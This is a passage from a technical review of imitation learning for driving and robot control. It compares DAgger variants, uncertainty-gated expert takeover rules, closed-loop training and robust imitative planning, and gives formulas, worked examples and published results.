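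For each synthetic example, the software takes a stretch of recorded driving and keeps its two ends fixed. It moves the midpoint by up to 0.5 m along each axis, turns the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth curve through the three points. The midpoint is the car's current position, so the network learns to return along the second half of the curve. The software discards curves that are too sharp for a car but keeps those that hit another vehicle or leave the road, because the human log contains no such events. Training adds penalties wherever the planned position overlaps another road user or the area off the road. The final version also switches off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so that only the penalties and a few auxiliary losses shape the plan in those cases.

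Bansal and colleagues tested five versions of the network in simulation, with 20 scenarios for each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the cloned version never recovered. Adding the synthetic recovery examples was enough only in the half of the scenarios with lower speeds. The two versions that had the penalties and gave less weight to imitation recovered every time. When a parked car was in the way, every version except the final one crashed in about half of the scenarios. The final version crashed in 10%, and some of those scenarios left too little time to steer around the parked car. Behind a slow car, the final version did worse than the next-best version, twice trying to overtake and grazing the edge of the road.

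Recovery paths don't address another kind of covariate shift. The map shows the car's recent positions, and in the human log a car near a stop sign is already slowing down. A network can learn to brake in response to that slowing instead of the sign. When it drives by itself, its past positions show no slowing, so it doesn't brake and the car runs the sign. Bansal and colleagues removed the past positions from half of the training examples so that the network had to use the sign.

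### Whether synthetic recoveries teach wrong habits

The labels on synthetic examples come from a curve-fitting formula rather than from human driving. Acerbo and colleagues, who wanted a car that follows others on the highway as a person does, rejected the method because artificial corrections could contaminate the driving style, especially in a small dataset. They did not test whether this happens. Bansal and colleagues had the same concern and gave each synthetic example a tenth of the weight of a real one. Their final version drove far better than the cloned one, but it was further from the human path on ordinary recorded driving. The penalties could have caused this loss of likeness as much as the synthetic examples.

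Acerbo and colleagues instead added a steep penalty to the training loss for any planned path that crosses a lane boundary or reaches the vehicle ahead. In a simulation of one recorded drive, the cloned policy left its lane after a few seconds, while the penalised one stayed in it. On an artificial bend, the penalised policy still broke a safety limit in three scenarios, all with a slow vehicle ahead. The penalty acts only during training, so it makes violations less likely but does not rule them out.

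Perturbation is still in use. In *ELLIPSE*, Dong, Chung and colleagues (2026) used it to train a stair-climbing robot. They combined neighbouring laser scans into a dense 3D map and computed what the sensor would have measured from positions slightly off the human's path. They labelled each new position with the rest of the human's path as it appears from there, so they needed no separate formula for the recovery. They warn that these examples don't by themselves make the robot's uncertainty estimates reliable.

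### Penalising the policy for unfamiliar states

The next method needs neither new labels nor a designer's guess about likely disturbances. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, or DRIL (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020), trains an ensemble of networks on the expert's log and uses their disagreement as a signal that the policy has reached states unlike those in the log. Training then alternates between ordinary cloning on the log and reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts by itself and receives a cost of +1 when the ensemble's variance is above a threshold q, and −1 otherwise. The threshold is a high percentile of the variance on the expert's data. By lowering this cost, the policy learns to return to states where the networks agree.

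Brantley and colleagues prove a bound that is also linear in T:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + 3u\kappa\epsilon T$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the margin by which training misses the best possible result, and u has the same meaning as for DAgger. Each way of dividing the states into a familiar set and the rest gives a ratio, which is the largest factor by which any candidate policy could visit a familiar state more often than the expert does, divided by the smallest ensemble variance outside the set. $\kappa$ is the smallest of these ratios. In a toy problem with three states, one of which the expert never visits, the networks' outputs for that state are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12, so $\kappa$ is at most 12. With the earlier figures of u = 10, $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and T = 600, the bound is then 216 extra bad steps, fewer than 360 but many more than DAgger's 6.

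The proof covers only discrete actions. It also requires the ensemble's networks to disagree in every state outside the familiar set. If they agree in even one of those states, the smallest variance is close to 0 and $\kappa$ can become so large that the bound is too loose to be useful.

DRIL performed well in all 500 trials on the toy problem, while cloning did well on average but very badly in some trials. DRIL also beat cloning in most of six Atari games. In six simulated control tasks, it did about as well as cloning, except on a two-legged walker, where it did clearly better. Brantley and colleagues did not test it on driving. Their Atari runs took up to 20 million steps of trial and error, so a driving version would have to train in a simulator.

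The cloning updates are essential because a familiar action can still be a bad one. Suppose a demonstrator takes a wrong turn one time in ten at the same junction. Both turns are in the log, so the ensemble's members are unlikely to disagree much about either. A policy that always takes the wrong turn would receive no penalty for unfamiliarity, and only the cloning loss would penalize it.

### Closed-loop training against logged driving

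A simulator can also run the drives that DAgger needs, and the human's recorded path can replace the expert's labels. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, train a planner this way. The planner starts from a recorded moment and plans six seconds ahead. The simulated car follows the first two seconds of the plan and ends up slightly off the human's path, and the planner replans from there. Training compares each plan with the rest of the path the human drove. Nobody has to label the new states, because the method assumes that the right response to any drift is to rejoin the human's path.

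This could teach the car to swerve back abruptly, or to aim for a path it can no longer reach, so Yadav and colleagues measured comfort. On the nuScenes dataset, the share of sudden changes in acceleration above the comfort limit fell from 0.44% with ordinary training to 0.10%, so the corrections were gentle, at least over six seconds.

The title refers to how training assigns blame for an error. Training normally traces an error back through the whole calculation and adjusts every weight that contributed. If it traces the error back through the car's movement, it can reduce the error of a later plan by changing an earlier one, so that the car arrives somewhere easier to plan from. Yadav and colleagues stop the tracing at each point where the planner starts again, so every plan has to deal with the drift as it is. Without this cut, a planner had its fewest collisions at exactly the replanning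 interval used in training and did worse at others, whereas a planner trained with the cut also worked at shorter intervals. Their explanation for this difference is a hypothesis, though the pattern held for all three training intervals they tried.

When the planner made a single six-second plan, closed-loop training made little difference to collisions. When it planned again every half second, the results were:

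| Dataset | Collisions, ordinary training | Collisions, closed-loop training | Off-road, ordinary training | Off-road, closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

Collisions fell by up to 35% in relative terms, and departures from the road by up to 67%. But compounding error remains. Even with closed-loop training, collisions on all three datasets were more frequent when the planner replanned every half second than every two seconds, although frequent replanning gives it fresher information. A collision rate of 3.08% also means about one collision in every 32 six-second drives.

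Part of that rate probably comes from the simulator. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, so a following vehicle whose driver would have braked in reality hits it. Yadav and colleagues tried to make the traffic react by using a model to predict its movements, but the predicted vehicles mostly reproduced their recorded paths. They tested with the same kind of replay they used for training, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in traffic that responds.

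NVIDIA found that optimising PilotNet for the simulator made real driving worse, so such gains can fail to carry over. Acerbo and colleagues faced the reverse problem because they trained on real driving and tested in simulation. They had to build detailed models of their car and the traffic, since a simulated car that responds differently from the real one leads the policy into different states. ChauffeurNet did carry over to a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns as it had in simulation. Bansal and colleagues support this with videos but give no distance driven or rate of human takeovers, and they say the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

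## Second view: let the policy act only where it is familiar

DAgger chooses at random between the policy and the expert, whatever state the car is in, so a half-trained policy can get control just as the car reaches a parked truck. Researchers who hold the second view replace this random choice with a gating rule, which gives the policy control only in states where it seems reliable (the permitted set) and leaves the expert in control everywhere else.

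The rules below apply during training, when an expert can take over. They must let the policy drive enough to produce examples of recovery, but not so freely that the car crashes.

### SafeDAgger and the discrepancy rule

One simple criterion is whether the policy would do roughly what the expert would do. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call a state safe for the policy if

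$$\lVert \pi(s) - \pi^*(s) \rVert^2 \le \tau$$

The discrepancy rule sets τ to 0.0025. Steering commands run from −1 to 1, so the policy may differ from the expert by up to √τ = 0.05, or 5% of the maximum steering in one direction. After plain cloning, the policy was within this limit on about 78% of the training frames.

Checking the condition directly requires an expert action at every step, which is also what makes DAgger laborious with a human expert. SafeDAgger avoids this with a second, smaller network, the safety policy. It takes the image features that the driving network has already computed and predicts whether the discrepancy exceeds τ. Zhang and Cho argue that this yes-or-no prediction is easier to learn than steering. When the safety policy predicts yes, the expert drives, and SafeDAgger adds only those frames to the training data.

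They tested this in the racing simulator TORCS, training on seven tracks and testing on three others. The expert was a program that knew the positions of all the cars. SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 frames in its three rounds. DAgger collected up to 390,000 frames per round and trained on a random sample the same size as SafeDAgger's. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove the test tracks by itself without a fault, while DAgger improved more slowly. With the safety policy, even the policy trained only by cloning completed its laps perfectly, and the expert had to drive only 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic.

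The discrepancy here covers only steering. If the expert would steer straight toward a stationary car and brake, a policy that steers the same way but does not brake still passes the test. The safety policy can also be wrong, and the method does not limit how often. The conference version has a more modest title, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (2017).

### DropoutDAgger

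A single threshold for all states is hard to choose. A steering error of half a degree does little harm on an empty road and may cause a crash beside a wall, so a threshold strict enough for the wall is needlessly strict elsewhere. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, raised this objection and proposed taking the policy's doubt into account as well. Their rule uses Monte Carlo dropout to draw N actions $a_j$ for the same observation. It then calculates the share of these actions that lie within τ of the expert's action $a^*$:

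$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\lVert a^* - a_j\rVert \le \tau\}$$

The policy acts if the share of the N outputs that fall within τ is at least p, and its action is the average of all N outputs. In an unfamiliar state the outputs scatter, so fewer of them fall within τ.

Menda and colleagues compared rules by the score that the expert and the policy earned together during data collection. The first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Of the rules that let the policy act, only DropoutDAgger kept this score at the expert's level even when random noise distorted the policy's observations. In the second test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to leave a room 100 metres square through a 20-metre exit. The policy received only noisy range measurements, while the expert knew the car's exact position. DropoutDAgger and the discrepancy rule were both safe,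 but the policy learned better with DropoutDAgger.

The rule does not limit the action the car carries out. Suppose τ is 0.3 and p is 0.6, the values used for the running robot, and the expert's action is 0. If six of ten outputs are 0 and the other four are 2, the share is 0.6 and the policy may act. The car then carries out the average, 0.8, which is well outside the permitted distance of 0.3.

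### EnsembleDAgger

A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, turned discrepancy and doubt into two separate conditions. The policy is now an ensemble, with mean action $\bar a$ and variance $\sigma^2$. It acts only if both

$$\lVert \bar a - a^* \rVert^2 \le \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

The first condition is the discrepancy rule, applied to the mean action, and the second is the doubt rule. If either fails, the expert acts.

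For an expert steering angle of 2.5 degrees, the thresholds τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05 allow a discrepancy of up to about 0.71 degrees and a standard deviation among the networks of up to about 0.22 degrees.

| Outputs of the five networks (degrees) | Mean | Squared discrepancy | Variance | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.004 | Policy |
| 0, 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 | Expert |
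| 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.25 | 0.004 | Expert |

The first two ensembles output the same action, and the discrepancy rule alone would accept both. But the networks that output 0, 4, 1, 3 and 2 come close to the expert only because their errors cancel, which may not happen a moment later. In the last row, all five networks share the same error, and the doubt rule alone would let them steer 1.5 degrees away from the expert.

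Menda and colleagues justify the combination with five assumptions:

1. The expert avoids failure states and rarely goes near them, so states unlike those in the expert's drives are probably closer to failure.
2. The ensemble's doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is. It can therefore stand in for closeness to failure when no model of the danger is available.
3. Keeping the probability of failure low requires a limit on the discrepancy between the action taken and the expert's.
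4. Ideally this limit depends on the state and is tighter near failure.
5. The allowed discrepancy should therefore shrink as doubt grows.

According to one sentence of the paper, the limit should be a "monotonically increasing function of doubt", which would allow the policy the largest errors where it is least sure. This is almost certainly a slip, since the next sentence describes experiments with a limit proportional to the inverse of doubt. The final rule is a coarse version of a limit that shrinks as doubt grows. It allows a squared discrepancy of up to τ when the doubt is at most χ, and above χ the policy may not act at all. Menda and colleagues chose this rule because two thresholds are easier to interpret than a whole curve.

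They also assume that the expert mostly acts one way in each state. At a fork, the networks may all output the average of left and right with little doubt, and only the discrepancy rule would then stop the car from driving between the roads.

The argument depends mostly on the first assumption, and whether unfamiliar really means dangerous is a question for later. Menda and colleagues concede that the assumption fails at what they call bottlenecks, where the expert has to pass close to danger repeatedly to reach its goal. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, for instance, the policy may have very low uncertainty because its training data included hundreds of similar streets, but a small error still ends in a collision.

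### The pendulum and HalfCheetah

Neither of the experiments in the 2018 paper involves driving. The first uses an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Its state is an angle and a rate of rotation, so a two-dimensional plot can show the whole permitted set. The motor is weak, so from some states even the expert, a known control formula, cannot bring the rod upright. A run therefore fails when it leaves the region from which the expert can still recover.

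Menda and colleagues first adjusted the thresholds in each round so that the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule had permitted sets of equal size. Under the doubt rule, the set lay close to the states the expert had labeled. The policy carried the rod to the edge of the familiar states and the expert took over from there, so each run added new and useful examples. Under the discrepancy rule, the set was scattered across the state space and included regions, often dangerous ones, where the policy's curve crossed the expert's by chance. The discrepancy rule also kept the policy from acting in some states near the data, so the runs seldom strayed from the expert's path and added little beyond what cloning would have provided.

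When the thresholds were fixed in advance, as an engineer would have to do, the doubt rule had no failures in 180 runs (six rounds of training, repeated 30 times). The discrepancy rule failed in some runs at both thresholds tested. With the stricter threshold it failed less often, but the policy also learned less. The discrepancy rule's permitted set was many times larger, so some of its failures may have occurred because the policy was in control much more often. The comparison between permitted sets of equal size is therefore better evidence that doubt identifies safer states. If the runs are treated as independent and alike, 180 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

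HalfCheetah is much more complex than the pendulum, with 18 observed quantities and six joint commands. The expert was a trained policy, and the learner was an ensemble of five small networks. Over seven rounds, Menda and colleagues recorded the policy's score alone and its combined score with the expert. For any given loss in the combined score, the doubt rule produced a better policy than the discrepancy rule. Applying both rules always improved the combined score over either rule alone. It rarely helped the policy learn, although τ = 0.5 with χ = 0.05 gave slightly better learning than the doubt rule alone. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this task has no strict notion of safety. They take a high combined score as a sign that the robot stayed out of bad states, which is a much weaker measure of safety than counting the pendulum's failures.

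### Uncertainty-aware data aggregation

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, tested gating by doubt alone, with human drivers, in the driving simulator CARLA. For every image, their method takes 20 outputs from a network with dropout switched on, sorts them into a small number of bins, and computes

$$U = (TD \cdot H \cdot VR + \lambda\, SD)^2$$

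H is the entropy of the outputs, a measure of how evenly they spread over the bins. VR is the share of outputs outside the most common bin, SD is their average distance from that bin, and TD measures how much their distribution has changed since the previous image. The constant λ brings the two terms to a similar size. Control passes to the human when the sum of U over a short window of recent images exceeds a threshold. Summing makes the handover less sensitive to one odd image but slower to react.

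Cui and colleagues had twelve people drive for a total of two hours under each of three methods. In the first, control switched at random, with the policy driving 40% of the time, as in a single round of DAgger. In the second, random noise disturbed the human's driving, as in DART. The third used the doubt gate. They then trained a policy on each dataset and tested it at intersections in the training town and in a new one.

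| Method of collecting data | Infraction rate while collecting | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 20.05% | 58% | 44% |
| Random noise | 19.54% | 73% | 51% |
| Doubt gate | 13.83% | 74% | 61% |

The gate cut the rate of infractions (collisions, crossings into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb) by about 30% in relative terms, which is useful but far from enough for a public road. Its policy was clearly better than random noise in the new town, but only one percentage point better in the training town.

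The doubt score also helped in choosing among existing recordings. Adding the highest-scoring recordings to a small starting set gave success rates of 68% and 51% in the two towns. Adding the same amount at random gave 52% and 34%, and using every available recording gave 55% and 40%. Part of the gain from a doubt gate therefore comes from better data selection, apart from any effect the gate has on safety during driving.

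The system was slow, processing about three images per second with 20 outputs per image and the simulator running on the same computer. At that rate, a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel more than 3 metres between decisions.

### HG-DAgger

Human drivers cope badly with rules that keep switching control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger* (2018), point out that a person whose commands only sometimes take effect experiences something like a delay in the steering. Pilots in this position tend to overcorrect, which can make an aircraft oscillate. In HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger), the human decides when control switches. The policy drives until the human judges that the car has entered an unsafe state. The human then takes over, keeps uninterrupted control until the car is safe again, and hands control back. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the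 training data.

HG-DAgger also records the ensemble's doubt at the instant of each takeover. The policy outputs a steering angle and a speed, and Kelly and colleagues define doubt as the length of the vector of the two variances:

$$d(o) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C) \rVert_2 = \sqrt{v_{\mathrm{steer}}^2 + v_{\mathrm{speed}}^2}$$

C is the covariance matrix of the ensemble's outputs for the observation o, and its diagonal contains the variances. With variances of 0.004 and 0.003, the doubt is 0.005. Unless the designers scale the outputs first, the choice of units affects which variance contributes more to the doubt.

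The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of all takeovers. After 40 takeovers, for example, it is the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues leave out the earlier takeovers because those happened under less trained policies, which resembled the final one less. They write the threshold as τ, but it corresponds to χ in EnsembleDAgger because both limit doubt. EnsembleDAgger has no method for choosing χ, so learning it from a human's behaviour is the main advance. However, doubt at some of the averaged takeovers is normally below the threshold. At those moments, an automatic gate with this threshold would have left the policy in control even though the human saw a need to step in.

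The task was to weave between stationary cars, about 30 metres apart, on a one-way road with two lanes. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human actions and went through five further rounds of up to 2,000 actions each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent steering delay made the human's labels less reliable.

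They then checked whether the learned threshold means anything. They started the final policy from states inside and outside the permitted set and let it drive without help:

| Start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Outside the permitted set | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

When the car started inside the permitted set, the collision rate was about 12 times lower and the departure rate about 20 times lower, so doubt did separate better starts from worse ones. But a collision every 1.6 kilometres is still very frequent. The starts were hard, with the nearest stationary car in each lane less than 8 metres ahead and the car's heading up to 15 degrees off. They were also up to 6 metres from the median of a road whose lanes were 3 metres wide. If the median is the line between the two lanes,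 some starts were off the road, and excluding those alone would have made the permitted set look good. The experiment also tested only the starting state, because no gate operated once the car moved.

Over 40 random arrangements of cars, the learned threshold was also close to the best possible for making the permitted set match the free road and exclude parked cars and the area off the road. An engineer who guessed the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of three. In an illustration for one arrangement, a threshold three times as high as the learned one labelled dangerous areas as safe, and one a third as high labelled much of the free road as dangerous.

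Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In five test arrangements, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger's had one of each, and HG-DAgger's had none. The reported rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre. Kelly and colleagues say that so little data limits the statistical significance, and that the results mainly suggest that the method should be tested further on real vehicles. They also warn against using HG-DAgger where a human cannot recognise danger and react quickly, which could be a serious restriction on a highway.

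### What each rule guarantees

| Method | The policy acts when | Limit on the discrepancy of the action taken |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | a network predicts a squared discrepancy of at most τ | None if the prediction is wrong |
| DropoutDAgger | enough outputs lie within τ of the expert's action | None, because the average may lie outside |
| EnsembleDAgger | squared discrepancy is at most τ and variance at most χ | √τ |
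| Uncertainty-aware aggregation | recent doubt is below a threshold | None |
| HG-DAgger | the human has not taken over | None except the human's judgement |

Only EnsembleDAgger limits the discrepancy by construction, and to do so it needs the expert's action at every step. A program can easily supply this, but a human would have to keep steering while the policy drives, with the loss of accuracy that Kelly and colleagues describe.

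Even this limit applies only to each single step. In the one-line model of the car, it limits the push b, while the growth factor a still depends on how the policy responds to being off-centre. Suppose the steering angles in the earlier example are those of the front wheels and the wheelbase is 2.7 metres. A constant error of 0.71 degrees then puts the car on a curve with a radius of about 220 metres, and on a straight road the car uses up its margin of 0.85 metres after travelling 19 metres. Normally the expert's command would change as the car drifted, so the discrepancy would pass the threshold and the expert would take over. Whether this happens early enough depends on the speed, the space available and the expert's skill at recovery, which the rule does not take into account.

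Menda and colleagues say they aim to let the policy take as many actions as possible while constraining the probability of failure. But the thresholds τ and χ are not probabilities, and no theorem in their work connects them to a failure rate.

DAgger's guarantee is hard to combine with gating. Zhang and Cho say that SafeDAgger inherits much of it if τ gradually increases. But once τ exceeds every discrepancy, the policy always drives, so the method is the same as DAgger without mixing and the gate no longer protects the car. In their experiments they kept τ fixed, which preserved the protection but meant this argument for the guarantee didn't apply.

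### Gating in 2025 and 2026

Uncertainty is still a common reason to call the expert. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists the triggers used in recent robotics research: trained safety classifiers, disagreement within an ensemble, combined estimates of novelty and risk, and signals from diffusion policies. *WISER-RL* (2026), which uses a robot arm to handle objects, replaces the ensemble with a single policy whose actions are slightly random. It measures uncertainty as the expected difference between two actions sampled for the same situation. Once that measure passes a threshold, a second model controls the robot for the rest of the attempt. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) added a separate estimate of risk, so that control also passes to the human in a familiar state if the robot seems unlikely to complete its task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that this rule is only as good as its estimates of novelty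 and risk.

Other researchers have moved away from variance. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe two examples from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The variance gave no warning when the car ahead turned suddenly, and it triggered a request for help on a curve that the policy could already handle. Their method, AIM, trains a network to output −1 for the expert's action in a state and +1 for the policy's action if the two differ by more than a threshold. This is similar to SafeDAgger's safety policy, but AIM adds a second training term that passes high values back to earlier states, so that the expert can take control before the policy makes a mistake.

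With a budget of 2,000 steps of the expert's time, AIM's policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 33% for cloning. The expert succeeded in 84%. Without the term that passes values back, AIM fell to 57%, so most of its advantage came from looking ahead. For HG-DAgger, the budget counted every step the expert watched, but for the methods with automatic gates it counted only the steps the expert drove, so those methods had more driving to learn from. All the experts were neural networks, and Cai and colleagues did not test the method with people.

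AIM keeps the discrepancy rule for deciding when the expert should hand control back to the policy. The handover happens when the squared discrepancy falls below a threshold. The rule is much more practical here than for deciding when the expert should take over, because the expert is already driving and the comparison needs no extra labels.

How often to switch control remains a problem. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) repeats the concern that constant switching makes the system oscillate, but adds that long human takeovers, such as those in HG-DAgger, can lead to states far from those the policy would reach. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that regulates switching with a gate based on epistemic uncertainty, commitment and cooldown periods, and a limit on the total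 number of expert steps.

Human gating is still used in driving partly because vehicle testing produces takeovers anyway. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses takeover data to improve a driving model and builds 596 closed-loop test scenarios from logs of real takeovers. The drawback of human gating is that it requires a person's attention. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) addresses what it describes as a limitation of HG-DAgger, which ties one person to each robot. Its own gate calls a human when the force measured by a robot arm differs from the predicted force, so one person can supervise several robots.

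Some recent driving research estimates the danger directly. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to project the paths of the car and the surrounding traffic a short way ahead, assuming that other road users do not react. In one of its two data-collection runs, the expert takes over when emergency braking on the current path would no longer prevent a collision, but changing both path and speed still could. Together with a better expert and a matched field of view, this trigger raised an existing policy's success rate from 55% to 66% on a benchmark of unfamiliar situations.

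Zhong and colleagues also found a problem for any gate that relies on agreement with the expert. They let a policy drive until it collided, then checked what a widely used expert program would have done in the moments before. In about 30% of those states, the expert's plan also led to a collision. A policy that copied the expert perfectly there would have had zero discrepancy, so the discrepancy rule would have left it in control.

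## Acting on uncertainty while driving

A gating rule can compare the policy with an expert during training, but not on the road, where no expert is present. Only one of EnsembleDAgger's two conditions, the limit on variance, can still be checked there. The designers must also decide what the car does when the variance exceeds that limit. It can slow down, stop, hand over to a fallback, or keep driving on a more cautious plan.

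### Learning the handover threshold

HG-DAgger set its uncertainty threshold using the moments when a human stepped in. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, found theirs by trial and error in simulation. Their policy is a network with dropout switched on that receives only a camera image. It learned to steer a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car around a track at 5 metres per second. The fallback is the expert, an optimising controller that has access to the car's exact state and plans 40 to 60 times per second. They prefer not to run it all the time because it needs a lot of power and computation.

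Their measure of doubt combines both kinds of uncertainty. The spread of the dropout samples gives the epistemic part. For the aleatoric part, the network has a second output, σ², which it learns through the loss

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

where y is the expert's steering and μ the network's. A large σ² makes the first term small where errors are usually large, but the second term makes it expensive everywhere else.

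Choosing the threshold by driving quality alone would set it to zero, which always leaves the expert in control, because the expert drives better than the policy. Lee and colleagues therefore award one point for every step the policy drives after something unexpected appears, plus T points if the run of T steps ends in success, whether the policy or the expert finishes it. They search with the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of thresholds from a normal distribution, runs the car once with each, fits a new normal distribution to the thresholds that scored best, and repeats.

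Suppose a run lasts 200 steps and an obstacle appears at step 100. An immediate handover that avoids the obstacle earns 200 points, and one 60 steps later that still avoids it earns 260. A policy that never hands over and crashes earns at most 100. The search favours the latest handover that still works, which leaves little margin for a slower fallback or an obstacle that appears closer. The search also requires examples of the kind of surprise the threshold is meant to handle.

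In the rally car simulation, the uncertainty rose when an unfamiliar obstacle came into view, and the controller took over in time to avoid it. But Lee and colleagues admit that the uncertainty increased "far later than would be ideal". In a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, the uncertainty grew with the size of the foreign object in the image. It was also so sensitive to the object's colour that they switched to greyscale images. A threshold tuned on one object may therefore not suit another.

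Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, propose a gradual handover, which blends the network's steering $u_N$ with the human's $u_H$:

$$u = (1-\sigma)\,u_N + \sigma\,u_H, \qquad \sigma = \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}$$

Here Var is the variance of the dropout samples and κ is a constant that the designers choose. When σ is 0.25, the network contributes three quarters of the command. The blend avoids a sudden switch, but the human has to steer continuously. Blending two good commands can also produce a bad one. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the human steers right, the car goes roughly straight ahead. Amini and colleagues trained the network on about seven hours of real driving and found more variance in tight bends, where they had less data. They report no drives with the blended steering.

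### Decision confidence and three warnings

DropoutDAgger counted how many of the policy's sampled outputs fell close to the expert's action. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, count how many fall close to the policy's own action, which requires no expert. They call the result decision confidence:

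$$\eta = P\left(\,|f^{w}(o) - \pi(o)| \le \epsilon\,\right)$$

For a camera image o, π(o) is the steering the car will use, and $f^{w}(o)$ is the output of a network whose weights w are drawn at random from a Bayesian neural network's distribution. The confidence in π(o) is the probability that $f^{w}(o)$ lies within ε of it, so if 65 of 100 sampled outputs do, the confidence is about 0.65. Near an obstacle, half the outputs might steer 10 degrees left and half 10 degrees right. Their average is straight ahead, but no output lies within ε of it, so the confidence in that average is 0.

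The car has three levels of warning:

| Condition | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at least 0.7, mutual information above 0.45 | 0 | Slow down |
| Confidence from 0.6 to just under 0.7 | 1 (standard) | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Confidence below 0.6 | 2 (severe) | Brake safely and ask the operator to take over |

Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks' predictions differ. It is high when each network assigns most of its probability to a different action, and low when all the networks predict the same distribution over actions, even if that distribution is broad.

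To choose the thresholds, Michelmore and colleagues first let the car drive towards an obstacle with the warnings off and watched where the uncertainty peaked. They prefer this to using recordings of another driver, because of covariate shift.

In the obstacle test, run in the CARLA simulator, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, the estimated probability of safety rose from 0.00 without the warnings to 0.90 with them, with a margin of error of 0.05. In the conditions of the training data it was 1.00, and the car never stopped to ask for help. This is a large improvement, but it comes from a single situation, and the thresholds came from watching the same kind of approach. The test shows that a danger the designers anticipated can produce a usable signal, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers they did not anticipate. Stopping also counted as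 safe, which is reasonable only if nobody is close behind.

In a second test, the car took the first exit of a roundabout with no warnings in use. The training data came from CARLA's autopilot driving at noon in clear weather. Michelmore and colleagues compared three approximations of the Bayesian network in that weather and in other conditions. A network with a normal distribution for each weight had a safety probability of 0.91. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow random search through the weights that approaches the exact distribution if it runs long enough, had 0.77. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect safety probability in the training weather, but its overall figure fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when rain was included. If a third of the runs were in rain, that fall would mean almost none of the rainy runs were safe.

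Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining in all weathers would fix this, and they suggest using such uncertainty estimates to decide where to collect more data. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo result also suggests that good warnings can conflict with good driving. They say the method's wide spread of outputs can help avoid collisions, but the same spread took the car outside its safe boundaries more often.

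### Robust imitative planning

A car that brakes whenever it is in doubt won't get far in a new town. Robust imitative planning instead uses the disagreement between networks to choose a path. It comes from Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. Their networks don't output a single action. Each one gives a probability density over whole paths, which is high for paths that the expert would be likely to drive:

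$$q(y \mid x;\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},x;\theta)$$

Here x is the observation and the path y is a sequence of positions $s_1$ to $s_T$. Each factor of the path's density is a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on the earlier positions, so the density at a fork can be high on both branches and low between them.

Filos and colleagues train K such networks, each on a different random sample of the expert's drives. The planner then looks for the path

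$$y^* = \arg\max_y \left[\; \underset{k}{\oplus}\, \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y) \right]$$

where the last term rewards paths that end near the goal G, and ⊕ combines the K scores into one. The worst-case objective takes the lowest of the scores, and the averaged objective takes their mean. Here is an example with invented scores for a car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle, leaving out the goal:

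| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | −1 | −9 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| Pass on the right | −2 | −2 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
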